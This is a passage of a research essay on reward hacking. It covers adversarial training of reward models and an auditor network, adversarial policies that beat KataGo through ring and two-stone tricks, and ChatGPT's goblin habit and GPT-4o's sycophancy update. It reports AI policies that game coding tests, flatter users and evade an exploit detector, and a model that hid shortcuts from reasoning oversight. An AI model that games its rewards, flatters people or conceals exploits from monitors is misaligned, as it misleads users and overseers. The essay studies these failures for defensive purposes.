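| Word swaps chosen using the model's gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94, 272 |
| Plausible word swaps suggested by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49, 83 |
| Unrelated sentence inserted | 2.33% | 0.03% | |

The reward model became harder to exploit, but an attacker that kept trying could still beat it most of the time. The defence was weakest against plausible word swaps, which leave the text more readable than the other edits do. This weakness is worrying because a policy normally writes readable text.

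The apparent strength of a repair also depends on how hard the tester searches. Tamber and colleagues trained a search engine's ranking model to resist random edits. When the attack used a limited search, this training cut its success rate from 72% to 9%. With four times as many steps and four times as many candidates at each step, the training cut the success rate only from 99.7% to 78%.

Protection against one attack sometimes carried over to another. Training a reward model on random edits also helped against gradient-guided swaps, and training on inserted sentences helped against both. But training against small internal shifts did not reliably protect it from inserted sentences, and the strongest version of this training raised that attack's success rate from 2.3% to 4.0%. Training on paraphrases, which had made Wu and colleagues' reward model more consistent under other harmless changes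 of wording, gave little protection against a deliberate search for exploits.

Tamber and colleagues then trained policies against the ordinary and the hardened reward models. The policies trained against the hardened models moved less from their starting points, measured by KL per token, and moved least when the adversarial training was strongest. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of answers from the 8-billion-parameter policies on 1,774 prompts. With the weaker of two KL penalties, it preferred the policy trained with the most strongly hardened reward model in 46.5% of comparisons and the policy trained with the ordinary one in 42.5%. With the stronger penalty, the figures were 45.8% and 38.9%. Both differences were small but statistically significant.

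Adversarial training barely reduced accuracy. The smaller reward model's average score on two benchmarks fell from 63.3% to 62.9% at high strength. The larger one scored 66.9% after ordinary training, 67.8% after medium-strength adversarial training and 67.1% at high strength. Training the smaller model took about nine hours on four graphics processors. These results suggest that some repairs take little computation and don't make the evaluator worse at its job.

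The evidence that these repairs reduce reward hacking is less direct, because Tamber and colleagues didn't count exploits in the policies' answers. A policy can stay near its starting point because it has found fewer exploits, or because moving away raises its reward less. The preference results make the first explanation more likely, but the judge was another language model and may share some of the reward model's biases.

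They also tested three reward models that other researchers had trained on 26 million comparisons, without any known adversarial training. Random edits succeeded in 86% of attacks on the model with 1 billion parameters, 57% with 3 billion and 84% with 8 billion. Larger models were not consistently more robust, so ordinary improvements in accuracy may not be enough to make reward models robust. All three models were of modest size, so the results don't establish what happens at much larger scales.

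### Training on a policy's own exploits

A policy trained to earn reward should find more relevant flaws than random editing. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes Adv-RM, a method that trains a policy to write unusual, poor answers that a reward model scores highly. It found such answers for a 340-billion-parameter reward model. Retraining reward models on these answers made the models more robust, reduced reward hacking and made later policy training more stable.

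In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared retraining the reward model with freezing it and training a second network, the auditor, to spot exploits from the reward model's internal activations.

In the first stage, a policy called the hacker earns reward for high scores and for getting past the auditor, while the auditor learns to catch it. Not every high-scoring answer is an exploit, so Beigi and colleagues pick the auditor's bad examples with a formula:

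suspicion = (1 − C) × G

G is how far the hacker's answer outscores the answer people preferred, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C measures whether the hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same internal direction as the preferred answer does. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the hacker's 4, G is 2. The suspicion is then only 0.2 if C is 0.9, but 1.8 if C is 0.1, in which case the hacker's answer is probably an exploit.

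In the second stage, a new policy trains on the reward multiplied by a power of the auditor's confidence that the answer is genuine. That confidence averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits that the reward model scored almost equally. With a power of 2, an answer with a confidence of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with a confidence of 0.21 keeps about 4%.

The table shows results for a policy with 8 billion parameters. "Retrained once" means Beigi and colleagues retrained the reward model on the hacker's answers, which is close to one round of the relabelling loop.

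| | Before training | Frozen reward model | Reward model retrained once | Frozen reward model with auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user who disagrees) | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Answer length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Gaming of coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |

Retraining once undid about 73% of the increase in sycophancy and 79% of the increase in length, but only 46% of the increase in gaming. It also lowered helpfulness by almost 9 points. The auditor did better on every measure, though policies still gamed the tests far more often than before training.

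Beigi and colleagues say the gap arises because a policy can eventually get around a reward model that has been retrained once, whereas the auditor checks every answer. But the auditor, like the retrained reward model, is frozen in the second stage. It differs because it trained for many rounds against a hacker that kept adapting, and because it reads the reward model's activations. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences, and several rounds of retraining might have closed much of the gap. It also doesn't measure how many new labels each further round would need, which is what the optimists and pessimists disagree about.

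The auditor needed little new information about quality. Its good examples came from existing preference data, checked against measures of the task, and the formula chose its bad examples. Choosing the bad examples by checking them against the real measures worked no better. But the auditor may miss an exploit if the preference data is mistaken or if the exploit resembles what people preferred.

### How far exploits and repairs spread

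An auditor trained on either sycophancy or length also protected fairly well against the other. One trained on sycophancy cut average length from 347 tokens to 178, and one trained on length cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. Protection against gaming the coding tests was weaker. The auditor trained on sycophancy reduced gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on all three problems reduced it to 21.4%. Training against one exploit can therefore reduce others, but mainly similar ones.

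Beigi and colleagues found that a policy trained to game only coding tests also became more sycophantic, with the rate rising from 36.2% to 58.7%, although it was not rewarded for sycophancy. This bears on the optimists' claim that a period of exploitation does little lasting harm, because correcting the reward for one exploit may not remove a general habit the policy learned from it. The policy was also rewarded for avoiding detection, so an ordinary policy might pick up less of the habit. Returning the policy to a checkpoint from before it learned the exploit would avoid the problem.

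Corrections may also teach a policy to hide an exploit instead of dropping it. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that an accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning cut openly discussed shortcuts by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Human raters could have a similar effect if they penalized only the exploits they noticed.

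### Plenty of scores, few new facts

Developers could train the evaluator and the policy together, so that extra computing power strengthens both. This resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another learns to tell them from real photographs. The second network always has real photographs to learn from, but an evaluator often has no such supply of correct verdicts, especially for answers people would disagree about.

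This gives the policy and the evaluator unequal access to information. The policy can get as many scores from the evaluator as the developer has the computing power to produce, and each one helps it find where scores are high. The evaluator learns about true quality only from labels, tests or other outside evidence. If a run scores a million answers and people supply 5,000 new comparisons, the policy gets 200 scores for every comparison. Each comparison carries at most one bit of information. More computing power increases the number of scores, but it doesn't give the evaluator more evidence of what people want.

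If the evaluator and the policy are trained together without enough outside evidence, the evaluator may start to reject harmless answers, and a policy that writes code may respond by filling it with needless checks. The evaluator may also write plausible tests that the policy's programs pass, even though both the tests and the programs miss part of what the user asked for.

The main reply is that judging may be easier than producing. Someone who couldn't solve a competition problem can still see that a promise to solve it is not a solution. If one label teaches an evaluator a rule that covers thousands of answers, 5,000 labels may be more useful than a million scores. Many of the exploits that policies have found are easy to recognize. People can reject a lone bracket or a page of gibberish without new information, so these exploits work because the reward doesn't reflect what people already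 know. Invented vital signs in a medical note are harder to catch, because a reader can't tell from a fluent note what the nurse actually measured.

Beigi and colleagues stored answers that had fooled the auditor and kept training it on them, so that it would still detect old exploits as it learned new ones. A developer can also add occasional expensive audits of randomly chosen answers, including ones that seemed fine, and train several evaluators on different data so that they have fewer mistakes in common. The audits matter most for the information problem, because they add facts about answer quality that neither the policy nor the evaluator had.

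## Go programs with a weakness that self-play missed

A shortage of correct labels makes reward models hard to retrain. The board game Go doesn't have this problem, because its rules determine who won and every finished game automatically provides a reliable label. Misjudging a position can also lose a program the game. So if constant opposition removes weaknesses from any learned evaluators, it should do so in Go.

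In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human in ordinary games. Its neural network has two main outputs. The policy head gives each possible move a probability, and the value head, which is the learned evaluator, estimates the chance of winning from a position. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search combines the two. On each visit, the search follows a line of possible moves until it reaches a new position, which the value head scores. In simplified form, the search picks the move at each turn with the highest

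average value so far + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the policy head's probability for the move, n is the number of visits to the move, N is the number of visits to its position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have led to high scores, and the second favours moves that look promising but that the search has rarely tried.

The search can correct the value head's error only if it reaches positions that the value head evaluates correctly. Suppose a group looks safe, but the opponent can capture it with a sequence of four particular moves, and the policy head gives each of them 5%. As long as the value head rates the alternatives about equally, visits follow the policy head's probabilities, so about 6 visits in a million reach the capture. A search of 4,096 visits will almost certainly miss it, while a search of 10 million will reach it about 60 times.

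KataGo learns by playing against itself, so it always faces an opponent as strong as itself. Its policy head learns to predict the moves that the search selects, and its value head learns to predict who wins. Idealised versions of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

### An attacker trained against a frozen copy

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. It learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's policy head to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random weights and first played weak early versions of KataGo, then later versions, then versions that searched more.

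The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, so the attacker could then pass and end the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

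The researchers repeated the training against the patched program and got an attacker with a different strategy. This took about 14% of KataGo's training compute by their estimate, or 10% by a later one.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows are for KataGo without the passing rule. The rule made little difference, since the attacker won 97.3% of games without it at 4,096 visits.

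The attacker forms a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a large ring, which the attacker surrounds from outside and captures. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it first, which is what an amateur would do. But for most of the game the value head gives KataGo a winning chance above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

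The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, yet amateurs beat the attacker. Other researchers had argued that such cycles should become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger.

People can learn this attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won when the bot started with nine extra stones, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, the forum user gennan points to a report that a much weaker player, ranked 5 kyu (an ordinary club level), also succeeded.

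Other Go programs have this weakness too. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but remarkable for a player that amateurs can beat. Humans have used the same trick to beat both programs and several others.

### Why self-play missed the rings

David Wu, KataGo's creator, offered an explanation in a post that the forum user luigi quoted in *Ars Technica article about go*. Wu thinks the network judges a group's strength by something like moving along it in every direction and adding up liberties until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the network would count the same liberties repeatedly and might treat a ring with 6 liberties as if it had 12 or 18. Wu estimates that this shortcut works on more than 99.9% of positions in natural games, and when it fails the group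 often survives anyway. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to learn a harder method that handles rings correctly.

Even when a ring does appear, self-play rarely exposes the mistake, because both players use the same network. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, the opponent rarely attacks it, and the ring usually survives. Suppose doomed rings appear in 1 game in 10,000, and the opponent captures them by chance in 5% of those games. Only 1 game in 200,000 then provides evidence of the mistake. In the other 95% of games with a doomed ring, the result reinforces the wrong rating. A value head that gave those rings a 95% chance of survival would be accurate in self-play but badly wrong against an opponent who knows how to attack them.

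Similarly, Lyu and colleagues' unseeded policies did not exploit a judge's flaws because they almost never wrote the answers that would have exposed those flaws. In Go, however, the player that should exploit the flaw also has it.

Self-play removes some weaknesses. An attacker trained against an early KataGo network did badly against later ones, so further training had apparently fixed whatever that attacker exploited. The later networks still had weaknesses, because self-play mostly searches the positions that two copies of the same program reach when both are trying to play well.

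### Retraining on rings

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. By May 2023, KataGo, playing without search, beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half the computing power of its original training. It won 47% of games against the retrained KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 at 100,000. The attacker still captured rings, but now built them at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

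Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One was KataGo's own retraining, which Wu had expanded to a few tenths of a percent of self-play games as people found new kinds of rings.

The second defence was nine rounds of alternating training, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo until it could beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo. While KataGo trained, 18% of its games were against the attacker and the rest were against itself.

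For the third, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods and might therefore miss the shape of a large ring. The new program used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, it reached the level of top human players.

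The retrained programs defended well against attacks they had already seen. KataGo's retrained networks no longer lost to the original attacker when they used some search, and the final program from the nine-round contest lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. The table shows how the defences did against newly trained attackers. The last column gives each attacker's training compute as a share of the defended program's.

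| Defended program | Attacker's method | Attacker's win rate | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the contest's last attacker | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
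| After nine rounds | Ring, by a separate attacker | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

In the gift attack, which was new, the attacker sets up a position where KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones, as if KataGo could then capture one back. The attacker has arranged the position so that the recapture would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, which the rules forbid. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves this rule forbids.

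The vision transformer's result is weaker evidence than the others, because its attacker used more than four times as much training compute as the program, which had trained only briefly. But even the original attacker, which had never played a program of this type, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, so the weakness is evidently not limited to convolutional networks.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separate attacker in the table hardly ever won once the defended program searched 4,096 positions, whereas the original attacker had quickly learned to beat the 2022 version of KataGo at that level. Over the nine rounds, training attackers to find new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, and that the obstacle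 is the computing power needed to find them.

The collection might have to be very large. The rings in the attacks vary in size, position and the shape of the stones inside them. To a person these are minor variations with the same answer, and an amateur can defend against all of them almost every time. The programs didn't transfer what they had learned from one variation to the next, and pessimists expect the same of reward models.

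The program that had gone through nine rounds became more robust but weaker in ordinary play. At equal search, it lost 66% of its games to the version of KataGo it started from. Robustness and ordinary strength don't conflict in principle, since perfect play would beat every opponent. But Wu wanted to preserve KataGo's ordinary strength and so gave the rings only a tiny share of its training.

### Reports since 2024

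*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists these attacks among KataGo's known imperfections, though it cites the earlier research and doesn't report a new test.

Also in 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed convolutional and transformer layers in one network. They played it against the original attacker 720 times, starting from positions that already contained rings. It lost 23.9% of the games, compared with 70.4% for a purely convolutional network of the same depth. The mixed network was also stronger in ordinary games. But Ju and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against it, and Tseng and colleagues' results show that a test against an old attacker can be misleading.

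Ju and colleagues' two networks both learned from a million human games rather than from self-play. The convolutional network still misjudged rings, so the weakness can't come only from self-play between two copies that share a blind spot. Wu says that rings are rare in professional games too. A network can apparently acquire the weakness from any collection of games in which hardly anyone attacks a ring.

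In July 2026, KataGo's developers released transformer networks that they describe as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, and in late August they began using them for self-play, according to KataGo's training website. Volunteers have contributed more than 106 million training games. The site's updates don't mention rings. Its strength ratings come from about 2.1 million games between KataGo networks and may be slightly inflated, according to the site, because the networks play only one another. A network could rise in these ratings while keeping any weakness that the other networks can't exploit.

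In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) that Shin received a two-stone handicap in the deciding game and had five hours to think, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. The article describes that game as mainly a contest over territory, without fierce fighting. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine, a much weaker player, had already beaten it after giving it nine stones. Shin lost a game even with two extra stones.

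### A trivial flaw or a warning

One could argue that the weakness never mattered, because self-play made KataGo strong against the opponents it actually met. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did. Fixing a flaw that makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions would be a poor use of a developer's time. On Bales's account of coherence, pressure towards consistency is strongest where exploitation is likely, so there would have been little pressure to remove this weakness.

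Greater strength has not been enough to remove the flaw so far. The KataGo of May 2024 was stronger than the 2022 version and had trained on rings for well over a year, but a new attacker still beat it in most games. The flaw may still merely reflect incompetence. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that KataGo was already known to struggle with positions that need careful counting, so a truly intelligent system might not have such weaknesses.

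The other reading is that improving a program's average strength doesn't reliably improve its worst-case strength. Go should be one of the easiest places to get both, because players can make only legal moves, results are clear, and programs are designed solely to win. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Timbers and colleagues independently trained an attacker that beat a copy of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo follows, in 90% of games without search and 65% at 800 visits.

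The second reading fits the evidence better. The flaw was harmless only while nobody was looking for it, and finding it took a fraction of the compute used to train KataGo. Once it was found, a person could use it without repeating the search. Whether such a flaw matters therefore depends less on how often it comes up in ordinary use than on whether someone has a reason to search for it.

KataGo went years without facing an opponent trained against it, but a frozen reward model faces one in every training run, because the policy is optimized against it. The policy is usually more constrained than Wang and colleagues' attacker, which started from random weights and had no limit on how unusual its moves could be.

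Training against more varied opponents might help Go programs. Some methods train a population of players with different strategies, so that if two copies of one program share a weakness, another player is more likely to exploit it. Wang and colleagues think these methods may be more robust than self-play but would need more computing power. KataGo's volunteers would have to use that power on a weakness that its ratings hardly measure.

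## Two faulty reward signals in ChatGPT

Hardly anyone attacks rings in Go, so KataGo's weakness went unnoticed for years. Far more people see ChatGPT's answers, about 500 million a week by spring 2025, yet faulty reward signals have twice given its models habits that OpenAI's tests didn't catch. One was repeatedly mentioning goblins, and the other was flattering users. Users found the goblins odd but often liked the flattery, so OpenAI faced very different pressure from customers in the two cases.

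### A reward that favoured goblins

ChatGPT lets users choose a personality, and "Nerdy" used to be an option. Its instructions told the model to use playful language and enjoy the strangeness of the world. OpenAI also trained its models for this style with a separate reward signal. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the signal gave especially high scores to metaphors about creatures, which nobody had intended.

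OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so it checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52%. The increases didn't look alarming at the time, and the cause remained unknown for several months.

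Both words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. Only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses were Nerdy, but they contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Goblins therefore came up about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in others.

The personality's instructions explained some of this. To check whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The Nerdy reward tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. An unbiased signal would do so in about half. OpenAI hasn't published how large the score difference was, but even a small one can matter over a long training run. The playful instructions also triggered the flaw often, since they encouraged the model to write this kind of metaphor anyway.

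### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality. But the company tracked the creature words during training and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality.

Suppose training raises the share of answers that mention goblins from 1% to 4% with the Nerdy personality, and from 0.01% to 0.04% without it. Both rates have quadrupled, so Nerdy answers still account for the same share of all goblin mentions. The habit therefore looks specific to the Nerdy personality, even though it has spread to answers without it.

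OpenAI describes a loop that could make the habit stronger from one round of training to the next:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain creature metaphors.
3. The model writes creature metaphors more often.
4. OpenAI uses some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them.
5. Fine-tuning makes the model even more likely to write creature metaphors.

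The first three steps are ordinary reward hacking. The last two put the exploit into the training data, where it can spread without any further reward. A 175% rise multiplies a word's frequency by 2.75. If that rise were repeated in each of three successive model generations, the word would end up about 21 times as common as at the start.

When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

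The evidence for this spread is circumstantial, since OpenAI doesn't report training a comparison model without the reward. But GPT-5.5 fits the explanation. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

### A repair that missed the next model

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the faulty reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. Based on the earlier figures, retiring the personality should have cut goblin mentions by about two thirds if its users switched to other personalities. Mentions in GPT-5.4's answers did drop.

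GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed the goblin references as soon as they tested the model in Codex, so the company added an instruction to suppress them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted the wording, which forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless clearly relevant to the user's question. The instruction makes the references less frequent without changing the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command for users who want the references back.

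OpenAI took about four months to get from its first measurements to a repair, and a model it released in late April still had the problem. A goblin in an answer does the reader almost no harm, and OpenAI says the problem didn't show up as a falling test score or a spike in a training metric. As with an inconsistency that loses an agent very little money, the harm was too small to make a repair urgent.

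OpenAI found the fault because mentions of goblins are easy to notice. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, people also spotted the instruction in Codex after GPT-5.5 came out, and the resulting discussion apparently led OpenAI to publish its explanation. If the reward had favoured an ordinary word such as "often", the same percentage rise might have been mistaken for a change of style. Training has probably produced other, less noticeable habits that nobody has measured.

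### The update that flattered people

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Within about a week, OpenAI had published two accounts of what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

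This can happen even if the main signal doesn't change. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 2 points and a flattering one 1 point, while user ratings give the frank answer 0 and the flattering one 3. The total reward is a weighted average of the two signals.

| Weight on user ratings | Reward for the frank answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 15% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
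| 30% | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The frank answer scores higher until user ratings make up a quarter of the total weight. If two changes each shift 15% of the weight to user ratings, either looks harmless alone, but together they make the flattering answer score higher. OpenAI describes something similar in its update, which also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

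OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier account, puts the mistake more simply: the company gave too much weight to short-term feedback.

### Why the tests looked good

Before release, the update scored generally well on OpenAI's standard test sets, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems.

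OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing it with the current version. These users seemed to like the update, but the tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had gone into the new reward. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in a test based on those ratings.

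*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that OpenAI tested a handful of candidate updates on users, who preferred the answers from one called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure of ChatGPT's success.

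OpenAI says some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. Three employees told them the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts don't quite match, but in both, experts had doubts and the company released the update because the user trials had gone well.

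OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed how it approves updates, saying it would add tests for sycophancy and block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if the user trials looked good. This addresses a weakness in how the company chooses between models, as well as the fault in one model. OpenAI also promised to let users choose between personalities, and this kind of feature later produced the goblins.

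### Whether people prefer flattery

Experiments since the update have tested whether people prefer flattering answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being someone whom online forum readers had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that supported or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical chatbot.

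Participants rated the quality of the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted the supportive chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Those who had discussed their own conflicts with it were 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Many participants described the sycophantic models as objective or fair, so they may not have known they were rewarding flattery.

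Cheng and colleagues compared support with disapproval, so some of the difference could come from a dislike of criticism. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot that presented several points of view. They had 500 people talk briefly with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots in random order, then choose one to continue with. People chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

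The appeal also seems to last. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week study of 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. Users of the sycophantic version consistently found it more helpful than users of the neutral one, and felt increasingly understood by it. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but these results suggest that tracking satisfaction with the chatbot for three weeks may not be enough to reveal the problem.

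### How much flattery people want

This doesn't mean that people want as much flattery as possible. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they talked to an ordinary chatbot for some decisions and to one instructed to be more sycophantic for others.

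The ordinary chatbot already gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. People liked the chatbot slightly less when it was made more sycophantic, rating it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a 5-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference could be due to chance.

Despite its flattery, the ordinary chatbot's advice wasn't harmful overall. Its users made more accurate choices on questions with a right answer than people who decided alone. Talking to it also brought people with opposite leanings closer together, though most of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to drive them further apart. More sycophancy weakened this convergence.

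*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy first while remaining respectful, one got no special instructions, and two were told to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. In one of the paper's studies, 200 people each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one version and then rated that version on 5-point scales. Separate automated tests measured how the versions behaved.

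| Version | Correct answers after a user repeatedly pushes a wrong one | Sides with both people in the same conflict | Respect rating, compared with the accuracy-first version | Satisfaction rating, compared with the accuracy-first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 19.4% | | |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 24.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
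| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People clearly liked the accuracy-first version least. They rated the other three about equally, even though one held out under pressure 60% of the time and another only 9%. A developer who relied on these ratings would reject the most reliable model and have little reason to prefer either of those two over the other.

Each version had only about 50 raters, so Naveed and Fain could have missed small differences between the three. They also can't tell whether people disliked the accuracy-first version for disagreeing or for sounding colder. The ratings and the accuracy scores come from different tasks, so participants didn't knowingly choose wrong answers. When another 198 people used the four versions to improve e-mails they had written, the finished e-mails were about equally good.

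Together, the experiments suggest that people prefer ordinary chatbots, which already flatter them, to frank ones, but gain little or nothing from further flattery. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that companies may already have set flattery at about the level users like best. It is harder to reconcile with HH's success in OpenAI's trials. But HH differed from the previous version in more than flattery, and OpenAI's users were having their own conversations instead of working through a set of tasks.

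### Complaints about too much flattery and too little

One obvious reply to worries about customer pressure is that customers got the GPT-4o update withdrawn within days. The rollback was faster than the repair of the goblin reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT's most vocal users hated the new version from the start. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

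These complaints worked partly because the flattery was so blatant, and partly because the people complaining saw it in a different setting from the raters in OpenAI's trials. Someone who gives a thumbs-up is judging a single reply to their own message, and may enjoy a compliment that looks absurd when it appears online next to a silly business idea. Milder flattery, given privately to someone who wants it, is much less likely to cause a public outcry.

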